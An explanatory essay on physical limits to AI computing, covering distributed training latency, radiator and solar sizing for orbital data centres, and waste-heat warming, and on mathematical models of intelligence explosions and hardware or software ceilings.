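Light in a glass fibre takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, or about nine million clock cycles of an H100. Whether this delay matters depends on how the work is divided among the chips.

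Suppose two sites that far apart train one model with a trillion weights. Each site has a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text, and then the two exchange their corrections to the weights. At 16 bits per weight, each site sends 16 terabits, which would take 0.16 seconds over a bundle of fibres carrying 100 terabits per second. If each training step takes ten seconds, the exchange adds less than 2% to the training time, and the sites could reduce that by exchanging less often.

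Splitting a model's layers between the two sites would work much worse for generating text. Each token would need a 10-millisecond round trip, which is half the 20 milliseconds available per token at 50 tokens per second. Distant sites can therefore train larger models or run more copies, but they can't make one model run faster.

### Data centres in orbit

All the electricity that a data centre uses ends up as heat. A one-gigawatt site that cooled itself only by evaporating water would need about 38,000 tonnes a day. Sites can use less water by blowing outdoor air over radiators, but in space there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates as

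P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

where ε is the emissivity (1 for a perfect radiator), σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, A the area and T the absolute temperature. At 50 °C, or 323 kelvin, with an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre radiates 556 watts. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so one megawatt needs 900 square metres of panel, a square 30 metres on a side. Infrared radiation from the Earth warms the panel and adds perhaps 10 to 20% to the area. A hotter radiator can be smaller. At 80 °C, 630 square metres would do, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

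The solar panels are larger than the radiator. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and panels that convert a quarter of it to electricity would need to cover about 2,900 square metres to supply a megawatt.

The design of SpaceX's AI1 satellite agrees well with this calculation. The satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiators (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). At 50 °C these would shed 122 kilowatts, close to the average computing load of 120 kilowatts given in SpaceX's *Starmind*. At the 150-kilowatt peak the radiators would have to reach about 67 °C. One satellite therefore does roughly the work of one rack on the ground, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

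SpaceX advertises "superior cooling" in orbit because heat radiates into space without chillers or fans. That saves electricity, but the radiators have to be launched. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh about 14,000 tons and take about 140 flights of its Starship rocket, at 100 tons each.

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission gave SpaceX permission to launch up to one million of these satellites. Amazon's satellite subsidiary, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the commission to refuse, and the concerns included collisions and failures to dispose of old satellites (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). SpaceX plans to start producing the satellites in late 2027. It must launch the first by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035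 and the rest by November 2040. The full million would support a computing load of about 120 gigawatts, a little over 3% of today's world electricity use.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. Google launched a test satellite on 1 October for a year of experiments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). It carries four TPU chips, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*, and has already sent back a haiku written by a small language model on board. Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 satellites.

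Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, forecast that the computing power added in orbit each month would probably exceed the amount added on the ground around the end of 2028, according to The News International's *Google's space milestone fuels Elon Musk's orbital computing prediction*. This looks out of reach. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* implies that most of the 30 gigawatts' worth of chips dates from 2024 and 2025, so ground sites were gaining roughly a gigawatt a month in those years. Matching that would take over 800 Starship flights a year, even if satellites needed only half as much power for the same work. Ground construction has sped up since, so matching it in late 2028 would take several thousand flights a year, while the forecast assumes hundreds.

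### When waste heat would warm the Earth

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates the same amount back to space. Extra heat released at the surface has to leave too, so the planet warms until it radiates more. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, a small increase ΔF in the heat flow F raises the temperature by

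ΔT = (T/4) × (ΔF/F)

The Earth radiates as if it were at 255 kelvin, so one extra watt per square metre would warm it by about 0.27 °C. Feedbacks, such as more water vapour in warmer air, raise this to roughly 0.8 °C.

One watt per square metre over Earth's whole surface is 510 terawatts. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, or 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases and other pollution they have added to the air trap about 3 watts per square metre. Waste heat would therefore become a global problem at a few hundred terawatts, more than a hundred times today's electricity use. Fossil and nuclear plants add heat, whereas solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway. Satellites would release most of their heat to space.

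If AI's power use grew 2.5-fold a year from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 510 terawatts in less than eleven years, though money, factories and power plants would all run short long before then. At Rubin's efficiency, 510 terawatts would support 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is the computing power of nearly 200 human brains for every person alive.

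## Would a hardware ceiling stop a singularity?

A hardware ceiling would rule out growth without bound, but it would not by itself prevent a fast and very large rise in AI capability up to that ceiling. How fast AI could improve depends mostly on feedback, because better AI systems can speed up the research that leads to still better ones.

### Three kinds of growth

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that several recent models of self-improving AI share:

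dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is its growth rate, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly ability feeds back into growth. When A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, but A grows 2ʳ times as fast, so each doubling takes 2/2ʳ times as long as the one before.

| Value of r | Time for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (for example ½) | 1.4 times the previous one | Slower than exponential |
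| Exactly 1 | Always the same | Exponential |
| Above 1 (for example 2) | Half the previous one | Infinite at a fixed date |

Only growth with r above 1 leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense, and the timing depends heavily on r. If the first doubling takes two years, A reaches infinity after four years when r is 2. When r is 1.1, each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, and A takes 30 years to reach infinity.

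### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, applied this kind of feedback to chips. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do all the research that keeps Moore's law going. Each time chips double in speed, the AI researchers running on them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

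Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had a more detailed model that included spending:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

In these equations, c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about 4½ years. Less money delays the singularity in this model but never prevents it. It takes 11 years at a tenth of that spending and about 21½ at a hundredth.

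Solomonoff did not believe the model's infinity was real. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down, but he still expected growth of at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He also saw that the model depends on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. Costs had fallen that way only because of radically new technologies, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered, the same induction Kurzweil makes with more confidence.

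His forecast of costs was good. He guessed that hardware to match a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would become 1,000 times cheaper in forty years, which would bring it to $10,000. An H100 does about as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and its 2023 price was roughly $10,600 in 1985 dollars.

The simplified model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but each has taken more than the last. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the research effort needed to double transistor density rose about 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, or roughly 14% per doubling. At that rate, each doubling in the model takes 57% as long as the one before, and the whole series takes 4.7 years instead of 4. Feedback would stop accelerating progress only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the last. Logic density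 now doubles every 5.5 years instead of every two, so the effort per doubling has probably risen faster since 2014.

### Adding a ceiling and a minimum time

Suppose chips have room for ten more doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold. Without feedback, they take two years each, or 20 years in total. In the simplified model they take just under four years, but the tenth takes a day and a half, far too little time to design and manufacture a chip. If no doubling can take less than six months, the total is 2 + 1 + 8 × ½ = 7 years.

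| Room for improvement | No feedback | Feedback, no minimum time | At least 6 months per doubling | At least 1 year per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (the estimate for silicon) | 12.5 years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 20 years | 4.0 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 40 years | 4.0 years | 12 years | 21 years |

A hardware ceiling limits how far progress can go, but how fast it gets there depends largely on the minimum time. Even within silicon's estimated headroom, feedback compresses more than twelve years of progress into about five.

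Weaker feedback saves much less time. If r is 1.1 instead of 2, ten doublings take 15 years, five fewer than with no feedback.

A six-month minimum is also optimistic for hardware. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory. If every doubling needed a new factory, the minimum would be about two years, and AI researchers would hardly shorten it. Better designs made in existing factories could arrive sooner, though manufacturing a chip still takes months.

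### Generation time

The equation treats growth as continuous, but an AI system has to exist before it can design its successor. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. He proves that ability can reach infinity at a fixed date only if infinitely many generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity.

If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, ability never becomes infinite, however large the gains. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first four rounds multiply ability by 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. After a year the AI is ten billion times as able as at the start, but its ability is still finite, as it will be after any number of years. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into six months, and ability becomes infinite in that time even if each round adds only the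 same small amount.

The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so infinitely many of them can't fit into a finite time.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. His examples range from decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, to months for better training methods, to seconds for rewriting the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model. The faster kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took more than thirty years to go from the first experiments to mass production in 2019, and AI could shorten that kind of development, but not to seconds.

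Growth can keep speeding up without reaching infinity. If ability's growth rate rose steadily, from 10% a month to 20% one month later and 30% the month after that, ability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every date. Ord considers this type of growth much more likely than a true singularity once models include the generation time.

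If the generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

0. Ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
1. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate itself rises.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much faster pace.
3. Ability nears a ceiling and levels off.

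The seven-year example with ten doublings follows this pattern, except that it hits the ceiling abruptly. The course from phase 0 to phase 3 is an S-curve with a very steep middle.

### Which ceiling comes first?

Chips are only one of the things that could stop such a rise. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
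- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** With ideal hardware and software, the solar system still has only one star to draw energy from.
- **The hardware paradigm.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The algorithmic paradigm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best that the same computing power could do.
- **Training data.** Some knowledge exists in no dataset, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.
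- **Earlier limits.** Progress may stall because of shortcomings in the AI that started the process.

The lowest of these ceilings determines how far machine intelligence can rise, so it may not rise far even if the hardware limit is distant, and two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

Some measures of ability can reach infinity without breaking any physical law. An AI that fails one task in 100 averages 100 tasks between failures. If it stopped failing, that average would become infinite, although its accuracy would have risen only from 99% to 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is similar. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI could do every task of the kind METR tests, however long, but it might still lack abilities those tests don't measure.

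### How GATE models a ceiling

GATE slows growth gradually as hardware efficiency H, measured in operations per dollar, approaches a maximum. The model multiplies the growth rate by

(log Hmax − log H) / (log Hmax − log H₀)

where H₀ is the starting efficiency and Hmax the ceiling. The fraction is the share of the original doublings that are still to come. With ten doublings of room, progress runs at half speed after five of them and at a tenth of the speed after nine.

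This brake has a large effect without feedback. If the doublings started at one every two years, the ten doublings would never quite finish, and hardware would be about 80 times better after 20 years instead of 1,000 times. The brake has much less effect when AI does the research. Adding it to the simplified Solomonoff model delays the ninth doubling from 4.0 years to 4.9.

GATE puts a similar ceiling on software because computer scientists have proved that many standard algorithms are already as fast as possible. Users choose both ceilings, so the model can show the effects of a given ceiling but not where the real one is.

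GATE's limit on total computing is more concrete. GATE assumes that heat caps the world at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is what 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power at the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for silicon. As computing approaches the cap, each new chip adds less usable capacity. If all that energy were extra heat, it would come to about 3.4 watts per square metre, slightly more than human-made greenhouse gases and other pollution now trap. The cap is therefore about as high as it could be without serious warming.

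### How far away are the physical limits?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that physical limits are too distant to matter this century. Considering only fundamental physics, they think 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year is feasible on Earth. If matching one human brain takes about 10²³ FLOP a year, that is enough to run 10¹⁷ virtual workers, around ten million times the world's population.

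Their claim concerns economic growth, which they call explosive above 30% a year. The AI chips sold through 2025 can do very roughly 10³⁰ FLOP a year, so reaching 10⁴⁰ would take a ten-billion-fold increase. At 30% growth a year, that would take 88 years, which supports their conclusion. But if computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, it would reach 10⁴⁰ in about 25 years and GATE's cap in about 21, though electricity and money would run short long before then.

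The figure of 10⁴⁰ also leaves out the engineering limits that have repeatedly constrained chips. Silicon at its estimated best would need roughly half the sunlight reaching the Earth to do that much computing. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish physical limits from "limitations of our engineering capabilities", and their conclusion covers only the physical limits.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that limits are so remote. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but gave six arguments against a runaway explosion. One is that physical laws limit any thinking machine, and that intelligence may have further limits of its own, as social life seems to. Primate brain size predicts group size, for example, and the prediction for humans is 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think people are either near such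 a limit or far below it. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy, who thinks the limits may be too distant to notice, gives a number. The best evidence comes from comparing models with people, and the roughly 100,000-fold gap in learning efficiency suggests that software, at least, is far from its limit.

Walsh also argued that returns diminish. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, an AI can improve itself forever and never become more than twice as intelligent. Yampolskiy replied that some shrinking gains still add up to infinity, such as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … This is correct, but the sum grows so slowly that it passes 10 only at the 12,367th term. At one improvement a month, that would take more than a thousand years. Gains like these produce an explosion only if the time per generation also shrinks.

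Computational complexity is a more precise limit. For some problems, each added item doubles the work, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Yampolskiy accepts this, but points out that an AI doesn't have to solve such problems to be far more capable than people.

Events have weakened another of Walsh's arguments, which both he and Yampolskiy considered among the strongest. Walsh wrote that being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns it, and that deep learning had not improved its own algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision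 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems have also sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would work.

### When software is the limit

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument that computers will soon match the brain cheaply, that people will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their conclusion that an early singularity is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

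How quickly human-level AI could improve research depends mainly on how much hardware is available when the software first works. If the AI needs the largest computer in the world, there will be only one copy at first, and it will improve research slowly. If the software arrives decades after the hardware, its owners can run huge numbers of copies at once. A ceiling on chip quality would not prevent this, because factories would keep making chips while researchers searched for the software.

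The world is already partway into the second situation. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at a running cost similar to today's, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

### Growth from software alone

Software can also improve much faster than hardware, because developers can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Economists have therefore asked whether software progress could sustain an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, with no further improvement in hardware.

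Suppose that all the researchers are AI systems, so the amount of research labour is the computing power C times the efficiency A of the software. In a standard model of research, A then grows as

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With C fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if doubling the research effort so far more than doubles the efficiency.

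Chan and colleagues cite estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and no other obstacle arose, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They warn that the estimates depend on limited data and simplified models. The model also covers only efficiency, so, as Ord notes, it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of each system.

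Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doesn't assume that AI can do all the research. In this model, AI has to both do a larger share of research tasks and use less computing power for each one. If it only took on more tasks, a fixed stock of chips would be spread more thinly, and if it only became more efficient, the tasks that only people can do would limit progress. With Tadepalli's estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited computing power would raise research output at most 6-fold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%.

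Tadepalli then estimated both kinds of progress from recent data, using METR's time horizons for the share of tasks. An explosion needs both returns to be above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and the efficiency estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49% of simulations. Efficiency was usually the weaker of the two, and existing estimates of how fast it improves differ tenfold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

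These results are weak evidence about whether growth will become infinite. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle this, because it depends on the entire future of the feedback loop. If a ceiling will end the rise anyway, the number of doublings before returns fall below 1 matters more, and the historical data cannot show that number.

The strongest objection is that research needs computers for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power at AI companies. In their basic model it does so easily, and an explosion could happen on fixed hardware. In another version, which assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, extra labour adds almost nothing without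 extra chips. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues say that very small experiments can already make such predictions possible, but that nobody yet knows how far this extends.

Training time is another obstacle. Leading training runs can take three months or more, which limits the main loop to about four cycles a year. More efficient training would shorten the runs, as would improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present pace beyond 2028. Models can be trained on coding and mathematics problems with checkable answers, but training in fields such as biology may have to wait for real experiments.

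### Hawkins's remark

Hawkins argued that self-improving machines would reach the same limits as ordinary progress, just a bit sooner. His premise rules out infinite computing power but doesn't show how high the limits are, and silicon and software leave enough room for machines to improve a great deal before reaching them.

Whether "a bit sooner" is right depends on the strength of the feedback and the minimum time per generation. If ten doublings remain before the ceiling, weak feedback cuts five years from 20, which fits his description. Strong feedback with a six-month minimum per generation cuts 13. Software loops can run faster than that, at least until they need new training runs or larger experiments.

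When technology arrives sooner, people also have less time to decide how to handle it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 happen within ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Technology reaches the same level, but decision-makers still think at their usual speed.
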